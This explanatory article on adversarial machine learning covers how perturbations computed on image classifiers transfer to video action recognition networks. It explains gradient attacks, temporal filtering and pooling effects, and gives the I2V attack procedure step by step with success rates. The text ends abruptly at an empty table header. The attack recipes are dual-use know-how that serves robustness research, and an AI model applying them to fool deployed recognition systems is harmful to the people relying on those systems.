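# Fooling action recognition networks with adversarial perturbations made on image classifiers

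## Video recognition networks and the transfer attack

An action recognition network takes a short video clip and assigns it one label from a fixed list of human actions, such as "drinking" or "opening presents". Like networks that classify photographs, it makes errors when someone adds a small, calculated change to its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define as an ordinary input plus a small worst-case change that makes the output wrong. The change is called an adversarial perturbation.

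An attacker needs a network's weights to compute a perturbation on it directly. Without them, the attacker can compute the perturbation on another network, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the unseen network, called the target. Success against the target is called transfer. Transfer between image networks of different designs was already familiar in 2014. Transfer from images to video is stranger because the surrogate is an ordinary image classifier, usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand labelled categories. The target takes clips, each a fixed number of frames in order, and can respond to movement that no single frame contains. Many papers call this cross-modal transfer.

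### The perturbation and its budget

Each pixel of a colour frame holds three values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower all three in every pixel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. With the usual ε of 16, the attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136, and a red value of 250 to anything from 234 to 255, the top of the scale. In symbols, a perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ.

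In earlier work on still images, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept to budgets of at most 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect by considering a unit that computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. For a fixed ε, the effect therefore grows with n, which is large for video. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels holds about 4.8 million values (computed). Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the weights. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the explanation to hold. Their main evidence is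 that an attack built on this assumption works.

### Computing a perturbation from gradients

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J(x, y), which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for the input x. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient of J with respect to x indicates whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss.

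The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Every value moves by the full budget, up or down. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any value that has moved beyond the budget. They used a step size of 1, with 20 steps for ε = 16. If its gradient keeps pointing upward, the red value of 120 reaches 136 after 16 steps, and clipping holds it there. Projected gradient descent (PGD), used in Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), runs the same loop but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

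Iteration has a cost for anyone who wants transfer. The perturbation comes to fit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share, much as a model can overfit its training data. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a remedy that changes how the steps accumulate. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients, each scaled to a common size, and steps along the sign of the total:

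g ← μg + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

The factor μ sets how much the gradients from earlier steps contribute to the current update. A direction that raises the loss at only one step therefore counts for less than one that recurs across steps.

In the input diversity method from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker sometimes alters the image before computing the gradient. At each step, with some probability, the attacker resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros, so the perturbation has to remain effective under small shifts and changes of scale. Xie and colleagues tested these variants with ε = 15 on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. The table gives the variants' success rates for perturbations computed on the image network Inception-v3.

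| Attack | Against Inception-v3 itself | Against Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| Iterated | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| Iterated, with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| Iterated, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Near-perfect success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. These two networks are also closely related. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples.

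Most later image attacks include input diversity by default, but it can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that on ImageNet, input diversity raised average transfer from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained one. Even with input diversity, the adversarially trained surrogate gave better transfer than the ordinary one.

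### How the targets take in time

Video networks differ mainly in temporal aggregation, the way they combine information from several frames. The simplest method runs an unchanged image network on each frame and averages the results. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, point out that such a network cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it, because averaging discards the order of the frames. Adding a recurrent unit on top, usually an LSTM, restores the order by carrying an internal state from one frame to the next. But the LSTM receives only the image network's final features, so it may miss fine movement.

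A 3D-convolutional network processes several frames together from the first layer. The filters of an image network are small grids of weights that slide across height and width. A 3D filter also spans several frames and slides along the clip, so one unit can respond to a moving edge. Carreira and Zisserman built I3D ("inflated 3D") from an image classifier by repeating each of its N × N filters N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N. The network's responses to a clip of one repeated photograph match the original classifier's responses to that photograph.

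Because of this construction, a perturbation that fools the image classifier must also fool its inflated copy before any training on video, provided the clip is a still and every frame carries the same perturbation. This guarantee no longer holds once training changes the weights or the clip contains motion. Inherited weights also cannot fully explain image-to-video transfer, because Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* that they trained their target networks from scratch on video.

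Those targets belong to three families that recur throughout this literature, all built on 3D versions of the image network ResNet:

- Non-local networks add to I3D an operation that relates features from distant frames.
- SlowFast runs two pathways side by side, one at a low frame rate for what the scene contains and one at a high frame rate for motion.
- The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) combines features from several layers to capture the same action performed at different speeds.

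Transformers use no convolution over time. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns every patch into a vector. Each layer then applies attention, which updates a patch's vector with a weighted sum over other patches, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 1,568 patches, and comparing each with all the others takes a lot of computation. TimeSformer therefore compares a patch first with the same position in the other frames, then with the other positions in its own frame. This cuts the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206 (computed from the paper's formulas). Attention spans the whole clip from the first layer, whereas a 3D filter in that layer reaches only neighbouring frames.

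VideoMAE, a transformer from 2022, attends across space and time jointly. Its distinctive feature is that it learns to reconstruct hidden patches of unlabelled video before it learns action labels.

Each of these designs mixes the perturbations of different frames along with the frames themselves, and the mixing can weaken them.

### The datasets, and how much time matters in them

UCF-101 holds 13,320 videos of 101 actions. HMDB-51 is smaller, with 51 actions and many clips taken from films. Kinetics-400 has 400 actions and roughly 240,000 training clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. Something-Something v2 contains videos of people handling everyday objects, and its labels, such as "pushing something from left to right", depend on the movement and hardly at all on the object.

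One can estimate how much each dataset depends on time by comparing a network that handles frames separately with one that combines them. For the first three datasets, Carreira and Zisserman's results allow a comparison of I3D with an image network whose outputs are averaged over 25 frames. Bertasius and colleagues compared TimeSformer with a version whose patches attend only within their own frame.

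| Dataset | Network that combines frames | Accuracy, frames separate | Accuracy, frames combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | I3D | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| HMDB-51 | I3D | 43.2% | 49.8% |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| Kinetics-400 | TimeSformer | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer | 36.6% | 59.5% |

Frame order adds almost nothing to accuracy on UCF-101. The two Kinetics rows give conflicting results, and the TimeSformer row is the better evidence because I3D differs from the model it is compared with in size as well as in how it handles time. TimeSformer's divided attention also adds parameters, but Bertasius and colleagues tested a joint-attention version with the same number of parameters as the frame-only version, and it scored 77.4% on Kinetics-400 and 58.5% on Something-Something v2. So single frames are largely enough for UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, but not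 for Something-Something v2.

This affects how to interpret every success rate measured since. If a network classifies a clip mainly by what is visible in each frame, perturbing each frame separately should often be enough to fool it. Most image-to-video experiments use UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, but Something-Something v2 is a more demanding test. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) used it to evaluate physical attacks against VideoMAE and two newer video networks, V-JEPA2 and InternVideo2.

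### What the attacker has

In the standard transfer attack, as Jiang and Chen describe it, the attacker has full access to the surrogate but none to the target. The attacker cannot see the target's weights or gradients, or query it by submitting trial inputs and reading its outputs. The attack is usually untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success.

An image surrogate adds a difficulty because FGSM and its descendants raise the loss on the correct label, which must be one the surrogate can output. ImageNet's categories name things like dog breeds and household objects. The frames of a clip of someone "catching or throwing baseball", an example from Wei and colleagues, have no correct ImageNet label, so there is no y for the loss J(x, y). The attacker can still use the surrogate's intermediate features, the activations of its inner layers, which exist for any image whatever its label.

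Wang, Guo and Wang, in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (2023), give two practical reasons for accepting this handicap: image networks are easier to obtain than video networks, and attacking through them is simpler. The first reason is somewhat weaker now because video networks have become easier to obtain. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), for example, computes its perturbations on VideoMAE, whose pre-trained weights anyone can download. Whether image surrogates also transfer better is a separate, empirical question.

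If a target model already misclassifies a fifth of the clean clips, counting those clips as successes inflates the attack's success rate. Wei and colleagues avoided this by drawing one video per class from those that all six of their target models classified correctly. This gave them 101 test videos for UCF-101 and 400 for Kinetics-400, so a single video changes the UCF-101 success rate by about one percentage point. They set ε = 16.

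### From query attacks to image surrogates

Researchers first used image networks in video attacks to reduce the number of queries. A query attack sends the target many slightly different versions of a clip and estimates the gradient from the scores it returns. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this takes a very large number of queries because a clip has so many values to probe.

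In 2019 Linxi Jiang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues shortened the attack by computing a tentative perturbation for the frames on networks trained on ImageNet, then correcting it region by region using the target network's outputs. When they wanted the target to output one particular wrong label, they succeeded more than 93% of the time, with an average of between 34,000 and 84,000 queries. That is still a lot of queries, but it is comparable to what attacks on single images needed at the time.

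The saving in queries implied that a direction computed on an image classifier also helps to fool a video network. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the two kinds of network have similar intermediate features. In December 2021 they presented I2V (for "image to video"), an attack that needs no queries. It computes the entire perturbation on image networks, frame by frame, and the target receives only the finished clip.

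## What temporal aggregation does to a perturbation

A video network samples frames from a video, filters them over short stretches of time, and then pools the resulting features or weights them by attention. Many networks also average their outputs over several clips of the same video. Each step can shrink a perturbation, and some can enlarge it. Most experiments on this are white-box, meaning the attacker computes the perturbation on the target network itself. These conditions favor the attacker, so a perturbation transferred from another network will usually succeed less often than the reported rates.

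### Frame sampling

For Kinetics-400, Wei and colleagues took 64 consecutive frames and passed every second one to their target models. For UCF-101, they used 32 consecutive frames. Skipping frames does not weaken an attack that perturbs every frame, because the remaining frames are all still perturbed, but it matters when the attacker perturbs only some of them.

As a toy example of sampling, suppose an attacker perturbs 8 of 64 frames, chosen at random, and the target network reads every second frame. On average, 4 of the 32 frames it reads are perturbed. This is the same one-in-eight share as in the full clip, but it varies from clip to clip, and about once in 420 attempts the network reads no perturbed frames. An attacker who knows which frames the network reads can place all 8 perturbed frames among them, which doubles the share to a quarter.

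SlowFast samples the same clip at two rates. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes an example configuration in which the slow pathway takes 4 frames from a stretch of 64 and the fast pathway takes 32. The fast pathway computes an eighth as many features at each position and accounts for about 20% of the computation. If an attacker perturbs 8 of the 64 frames at random, the slow pathway samples none of them 58% of the time (computed). The fast pathway still samples about 4, and side connections carry its features into the slow pathway, so the perturbation can still have an effect, but only through the weaker fast pathway.

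Sampling can also change how a perturbation varies over time. If the perturbation's sign flips with every frame, a target that reads every second frame receives a constant perturbation. Whether that helps the attacker depends on the filters applied after sampling.

### Temporal filters

Most 3D filters take a weighted sum over space and time together, but the R(2+1)D network from *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition* (2017) separates the two. Its first layer applies 45 spatial filters and then 64 temporal ones, each three frames long.

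*Toy example 2: filtering.* Each frame has a single value, the perturbation in each frame has size 1, and a filter with weights (its kernel) of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) averages three frames. If the perturbation is identical in all three, the output changes by 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the perturbation passes in full. If the three perturbations are independent, with random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical change (the root mean square) is √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58.

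The kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the earlier frame from the later one, so it responds to change. A perturbation that is identical in every frame cancels out, since −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Independent perturbations of equal size combine into one that is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 times as large as the perturbation in any one frame.

For any kernel with weights k, the filter multiplies a perturbation repeated in every frame by |Σk| and independent perturbations by √(Σk²). When all the weights have the same sign, the first factor is at least as large, and repeating the perturbation is the better choice. Weights of mixed sign can reverse this. An attacker can also vary the perturbation in a regular pattern over time, which works better than either option for some filters. The table extends the example to two such patterns, using computed values.

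| Perturbation in successive frames | After the averaging kernel | After the difference kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (+ + + +) | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Sign flips every frame (+ − + −) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sign flips every two frames (+ + − −) | 0.33 | 2 |

Neither a constant perturbation nor one that varies between frames is best against every temporal filter, and some kinds of variation are useless against a filter that detects change. A real layer has many filters, and an attacker without access to the target model does not know their weights. Attackers who add an adjacent-frame loss, which makes the features of neighbouring perturbed frames less alike, are in effect assuming that filters that detect change matter more.

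The inflated filters in Carreira and Zisserman's I3D begin as exact averaging kernels along the time axis, so at first they favour a perturbation repeated in every frame. The first-layer filters span seven frames. Before any training on video, they pass an identical perturbation in full and reduce perturbations that are independent from frame to frame to 1/√7 of their strength, or about 0.38 (computed). After training on Kinetics, these filters varied markedly across their seven frames, and those of the network that takes ordinary colour frames no longer resembled the ImageNet originals. Later layers also combine the outputs of earlier ones, so the stretch of video that can affect a single feature grows from 7 frames after the first convolution to 99 near the end of the network.

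SlowFast's slow pathway uses purely spatial filters until the last two of its four main stages, because Feichtenhofer and colleagues found that earlier temporal filters lowered accuracy. They suggest that frames sampled so far apart have little in common within the small area a filter covers. The pathway's early and middle layers therefore process a perturbed clip as separate images, which favours an attacker who computes each frame's perturbation on an image network.

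### Repeated and varying perturbations on real networks

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, compared perturbations that are the same in every frame with ones that vary between frames. They attacked four 3D-convolutional networks, using 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four classified correctly, and ran 30 steps of the basic iterative method with ε = 4, a quarter of the usual budget. The first version of the attack optimised the perturbations of all frames together. The second computed each frame's perturbation separately, with the other frames clean, and then assembled the results. The third constrained the perturbation to be the same in every frame. The success rates below are computed from the paper's reported accuracies.

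| Target | Frames optimised together | Frames attacked separately | One perturbation repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 99.7% | 99.0% | 82.1% |
| SlowFast | 97.7% | 94.3% | 72.5% |
| ir-CSN | 91.7% | 88.2% | 73.4% |
| X3D | 98.2% | 97.6% | 91.7% |

Optimising the frames together gained at most 3.5 percentage points over attacking them separately. Repeating one perturbation across the frames made the attack 6.5 to 25.2 points less successful. The filters don't explain all of this drop, because a repeated perturbation also gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust, one frame's worth instead of 32 (16 for X3D). Hwang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of separate perturbations to this extra freedom. In a white-box attack the extra freedom only helps, but when the perturbation is made on a surrogate, it also leaves more room to overfit.

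They also found that the effect of a perturbation optimised over the whole clip depends on its place in time. They took single frames from the attacked clips and repeated each one through a whole clip, so that picture and perturbation were both constant. Averaging over time would not weaken such a perturbation, yet I3D classified 61.1% of these clips correctly, against 0.3% of the original attacked clips. Clean frames repeated in the same way gave 69.1%, so most of the remaining errors came from the missing motion. SlowFast and ir-CSN behaved similarly. X3D differed more, with 45.9% for attacked frames and 67.4% for clean ones. When the researchers attacked a clip of identical frames, the resulting perturbations differed greatly from frame to frame.

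Some filters in these networks evidently differ greatly from simple averages. A white-box attack exploits these filters, but an attack computed on single images cannot, because the surrogate's gradients contain no information about neighbouring frames.

### When one frame is enough

Networks weight their frames unevenly, so a single perturbed frame among 32 can matter, though it would hardly do so if every step were an average. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) perturbed one frame at a time in 4,000 Kinetics-400 test videos, ten per class, to find the positions at which each network was weakest. Their I3D, a later version built on ResNet-50 that takes 32 frames, was much easier to fool through frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31 than through the frames between them. SlowFast was weakest at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29.

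In I3D the pattern follows from the first two layers. The first filter spans five frames and moves two frames at a time, and the pooling layer after it keeps every second result. The remaining windows are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The trained weights within each window have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has about 59% of the total weight (computed). These last frames are 3, 7, 11 and so on, which are the weak positions.

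This unevenness also matters for perturbations spread over all frames. If the five weights all had the same sign, then by the formula from toy example 2, independent perturbations on each frame would have 0.63 times the effect of one perturbation repeated on every frame, compared with 0.45 times for an even five-frame average (computed). But the average sizes of the weights do not show their signs, so it is unknown how strongly this layer responds to change between frames.

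SlowFast's weak frames are easier to explain, because they are the eight frames that both pathways read in the version Hwang, Kim and colleagues attacked. The third network, ir-CSN, skips no frames in its early layers and had no periodic weak points. Attacks on any one frame had a success rate of at least 75.4% at ε = 16.

They then attacked only the weakest frame for each network, which was frame 31 for I3D, frame 29 for SlowFast and frame 1 for ir-CSN.

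| Budget ε | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

One frame in 32 is therefore enough for an attacker who has the target's gradients. The attack finds whatever the network amplifies, which an attacker with only an image network cannot do. The weak positions also don't carry over from one design to another. Frame 31 is the weakest in one network and frame 29 in another that reads clips of the same length, and neither frame is weak in the other network.

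### Pooling, recurrence and attention

After filtering, a network has to reduce the features of all frames to one set of scores. SlowFast averages each pathway's features over space and time and passes them to a linear classifier. Because the classifier is linear, averaging the features gives the same scores as classifying each moment separately and averaging the results.

*Toy example 3: averaging.* Let each frame's margin be the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and suppose the attack succeeds if the average margin over the clip is negative. Clean frames have a margin of 2 and perturbed frames a margin of −6. If a share f of the frames is perturbed, the average is 2(1 − f) − 6f = 2 − 8f, which is negative only when f exceeds one quarter. In a 32-frame clip, the attacker must therefore perturb at least 9 frames. The attack in toy example 1 fails here because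 perturbing 4 frames leaves an average margin of 1. If the attacker perturbed only one frame, its margin would have to be below −62.

Real videos differ in how strongly their clean frames support the right answer, so each has its own threshold for the share of frames that must be attacked. *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) reports a test on a video search engine built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. With ten frames per video, the success rate rose almost in proportion to the share of frames attacked. Averaging should produce this pattern if the thresholds vary widely, whereas a common threshold of one quarter would have produced a sudden jump. The attack placed adversarial patches on the frames, so the result is evidence about the effect of averaging but not about what small perturbations achieve.

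A recurrent network does not dilute a perturbed frame in the same way, because its internal state carries the effect forward into later, clean frames. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, studied this on UCF-101 with image networks whose features fed into a recurrent unit. Their attack minimises

λ‖E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(y, J(X + E))

where X is the clean video, E the perturbation, J(X + E) the network's output and ℓ the loss on the correct label y. The first term adds up the sizes of the individual frames' perturbations, which tends to push whole frames to zero instead of shrinking every frame a little. The constant λ sets how heavily that term counts. There is no fixed ε, so the attack can use larger changes when it has fewer frames.

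The resulting perturbations were concentrated in the early frames and had almost vanished by the end of the video, yet the network still mislabelled the late frames. To test directly whether the effect spreads from early frames to later ones, Wei, Zhu and Su allowed changes only in the first few frames of a 40-frame video.

| Perturbed frames out of 40 | Attack success rate | Mean size of the perturbation |
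|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Perturbing fewer frames required a larger mean change, about 28 times as large with one frame as with 40 (computed). The effect also faded. In one example with eight perturbed frames, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

They then replaced the recurrent unit with average pooling and perturbed only the first 20 of the 40 frames. The attack succeeded 87.3% of the time against the pooling network, compared with 95.2% for a simple recurrent unit and 100% for an LSTM. Perturbations computed on the recurrent networks did worse against the pooling network, succeeding 66.7% to 76.8% of the time. But perturbations computed on the pooling network fooled the LSTM 96.8% of the time, more often than they fooled the pooling network itself. So a surrogate that ignores frame order was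 enough to attack a network that uses it. However, the networks differed mainly in how they combined frames, which makes this test much easier than transfer between unrelated networks.

The way a perturbation spreads through a recurrent state does not fully carry over to other architectures. When Hwang, Kim and colleagues ran the sparse attack on 3D-convolutional networks, it succeeded 81% of the time against I3D, 72% against SlowFast and 68% against ir-CSN. Their own single-frame attack had a higher success rate against all three once ε reached 4.

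Attention is harder to predict because its weights depend on the input. If eight frames have equal matching scores in TimeSformer's temporal attention, each gets a weight of 1/8 and the step is a plain average. Suppose a perturbation raises one frame's score by 2. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so that frame's weight works out to e²/(e² + 7), or about 0.51. If the perturbation lowers the score by 2 instead, the weight works out to about 0.02. An attacker with the target's gradients can steer towards making the frame dominate, while an attacker using an image network cannot control whether it dominates or nearly disappears. The sparse and one-frame experiments covered only recurrent and convolutional networks, so they do not show which outcome is more common.

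### Averaging over several clips

A full video is usually longer than one clip. Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D on 64 frames but tested it on whole videos, averaging its predictions over time. Feichtenhofer and colleagues took 10 clips spread over each video, cut 3 overlapping squares from each clip, and averaged the class probabilities of all 30 views.

Averaging probabilities across clips limits the effect of one badly misclassified clip, since no probability exceeds 1. Suppose a clean clip gives the true class 0.9 and some wrong class 0.05, and a perturbed clip gives the true class 0 and that wrong class 1. The wrong class wins only if more than about 46% of the clips are perturbed. With ten clips, that means at least five, so an attack on a single clip fails however strongly it affects that clip.

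This protection largely disappears if the attacker perturbs the whole video. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) attacked a UCF-101 classifier whose input is the estimated motion between the frames of an 11-frame stack. When they attacked every stack of a video, averaging the predictions gave results very similar to those for single stacks.

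An attack can also weaken if the target starts its clips at different frames from the ones the attacker assumed. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) tested this on C3D, an early 3D-convolutional network that reads 16 frames at a time. As the gap between the two starting points grew, the success rate fell, then recovered as the gap approached a full 16 frames and the repeating perturbation lined up with the clips again. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on position.

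One remedy is to optimise the perturbation over all its cyclic shifts, so that it works from any starting frame. Another is to use the same image as the perturbation for every frame, which makes shifts irrelevant. The two methods did about equally well on UCF-101. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, the repeated image succeeded against 70.92% of "shaking hand" clips, while the changing perturbation succeeded against 79.03%. One would expect a changing perturbation to help more on a dataset where movement matters more, but this result covers only one gesture on one network.

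Training over random shifts also worked for the flickering attack of *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020), which changes the overall colour of each frame. A universal version, computed once for use on any video, succeeded 83% of the time when the starting frame was unknown. Hwang, Kim and colleagues instead used the periodic weak points, placing a universal one-frame perturbation at four positions in every 32 frames so that one always fell on a weak frame. This attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against both I3D and SlowFast, but it needed perturbation budgets of 32 to 64, two to four times the usual.

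An attacker who computes each frame's perturbation on an image network avoids the problem, because each perturbation is made for a single frame and stays with it wherever the target's clip begins.

### Choosing which frames to perturb

Since perturbing a few frames can be enough, much of the later work tries to find the right ones. Inkawhich and colleagues ranked frames by the average size of the target's gradient and perturbed them in that order until the label changed. Without gradients, an attacker can remove each frame in turn, see how the target's output changes, and perturb the frames whose removal changes it most. *TenAd* (2025) describes this procedure and reports that attacks on these key frames alone outperform attacks on all frames. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that the search needs many queries,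 which later attacks reduce by training an agent to pick the frames. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still lists attacks on key frames, and on key regions within them, among the main threats to video recognition.

All these selection methods need the target's gradients or its outputs on queries. An attacker with only an image surrogate has neither, and would have to guess which frames the target skips and which it weights heavily. Perturbing every frame avoids this guesswork, because any frame the target samples will then be perturbed, leaving no clean frames to offset the effect.

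## Attacking each frame through an image network's features

I2V perturbs every frame of a clip independently. The frames have no correct ImageNet label, so Wei and colleagues instead change each frame until the image classifier's intermediate features point in a different direction from those of the original frame.

### The objective

Let x be one frame, δ its perturbation, and g(x) the features at a chosen layer of the image network, laid out as one long vector. In ResNet-101, a classifier whose 101 layers fall mostly into four blocks, the second block outputs 401,408 values for a frame of 224 by 224 pixels (computed). I2V looks for the δ that minimises

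cos(g(x + δ), g(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the cosine similarity of two vectors is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so doubling every feature leaves it at 1. The attack therefore has to change the features' relative strengths.

*Toy example 4: turning a feature.* Suppose a layer has two features, and the clean frame gives (3, 4), which has length 5. The correct class has weights (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The attack turns the features to (4, −3). Their length is still 5, but their cosine with the original is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25 = 0, and the correct class's score falls to 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

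Halving the features to (1.5, 2) would have lowered the score to 2.5, but it would also have halved every other class's score, so the classes would have stayed in the same order.

Whether the label changes depends on the other classes. The score of a class with weights (0.8, −0.6) rises from 0 to 5, so that class wins. The score of a class with weights (−0.6, −0.8) rises only from −5 to 0, which ties with the original class. The objective removes the evidence for the original label without specifying a replacement, which is good enough for an untargeted attack.

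Wei and colleagues justify the objective in much the same way, for the layer just before classification. If a network labels a frame correctly, its features at that layer must line up well with the weights of the correct class, so turning the features away lowers that class's score. But I2V attacks a middle layer, well before any class weights apply, and the target's class weights decide the outcome. The argument therefore also assumes that the disturbance survives the layers that follow and that it appears in a network the attacker has never seen.

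The toy example also allows lower cosines than a real layer might. The layers that Wei and colleagues attacked in two of their image networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, are the outputs of ReLU functions, which replace every negative value with zero. A feature of −3 therefore cannot occur, and the cosine cannot fall below 0. To reach 0, the attack would have to set every feature that was active in the clean frame to zero and activate others. From (3, 4), where both features are active, the lowest cosine it can reach is 0.6, at a point such as (5, 0). Real feature maps usually contain many zeros, so the attack has more inactive features to activate and can lower the cosine further.

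### Running the attack

For each frame, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the clean frame's features at the chosen layer.
2. Set every value of δ to 0.01/255.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed frame and those of the clean one, and its gradient with respect to δ.
4. Update δ with Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, using a step size of 0.005. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 60 updates.
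5. Clip δ so that no value exceeds the budget of ε = 16, and add it to the frame.

The attacker then puts the perturbed frames back in their original order and submits the clip to the target.

The perturbation δ starts at 0.01/255 because starting at exactly zero would give the optimiser no direction to follow. With δ at zero, the two feature vectors coincide and their cosine is 1, its maximum, where the gradient is zero. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.01/255 is a hundredth of one grey level, which is invisible but enough to produce a gradient. Wei and colleagues took this starting value from the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su.

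Adam makes up for the small size of the first gradients. It divides a running average of each value's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A value whose gradient keeps its sign moves by about 0.005 per step, or 1.3 grey levels, whatever the gradient's size, and reaches the budget after about 13 of the 60 steps (computed). If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average gradient stays near zero and the value moves less, much as in the momentum attack on images. I2V's published algorithm clips only once, after the last step, whereas the basic iterative method clips after every step.

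Attacking a 32-frame clip takes 1,920 gradient computations (a calculated figure), each on a single image. No frame's perturbation depends on another's, so the attacker can compute them all at the same time.

Because I2V perturbs each frame independently, with a fixed start and no random step, identical frames receive identical perturbations. In a clip without motion, every frame therefore receives the same perturbation, which averaging filters pass in full and difference filters cancel. In a clip with motion, the perturbations differ to the extent that the frames do, but the objective does not steer them towards a pattern that the target's filters would amplify.

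Hwang, Zhang and colleagues lost little by attacking frames separately, but they had the target's own gradients, which I2V lacks.

### Choosing the layer and the step size

Wei and colleagues tested settings for the attack against their six target networks trained on Kinetics-400, using the second block of ResNet-101. With a small step size or few iterations, the success rate was lower because the perturbation had not developed far enough. A larger step size gave good results in fewer iterations. They settled on the values given above.

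They then tried four layers in each of four image networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet. One of these, SqueezeNet, is a small network built from units called Fire modules.

| Image network | Layers tried, from input to output |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | ReLU 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| ResNet-101 | Blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | Fire modules 1, 3, 5 and 8 |
| VGG-16 | ReLU 1, 5, 9 and 13 |

In each network, the second or third of the four layers worked best. The earliest layers may work less well because they respond to edges and colours, which can change a lot without altering what later layers recognise. The last layers may work less well because they are specialised for ImageNet's categories, and features that distinguish dog breeds, for example, are of little use for recognising actions.

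Wei and colleagues selected the settings through trials on the same Kinetics-400 targets they attacked, which an attacker without access to those targets could not have done. The Kinetics-400 success rates are therefore probably a little too high. UCF-101 is a fairer test because the settings come from another dataset, although its targets are fine-tuned versions of the Kinetics-400 ones.

### Success by surrogate, and dispersion reduction

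Nobody had attacked video networks purely through image networks before, so Wei and colleagues had to adapt another method for comparison. They chose dispersion reduction, which its inventors designed to make perturbations transfer from one vision task to another, such as from classification to object detection. The method minimises the standard deviation of a layer's features, which reduces the contrast between strong and weak features and makes the image harder to recognise.

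The table gives the average success rate over the six targets, computed from the published results for each one.

| Surrogate | I2V, UCF-101 | I2V, Kinetics-400 | Dispersion reduction, UCF-101 | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
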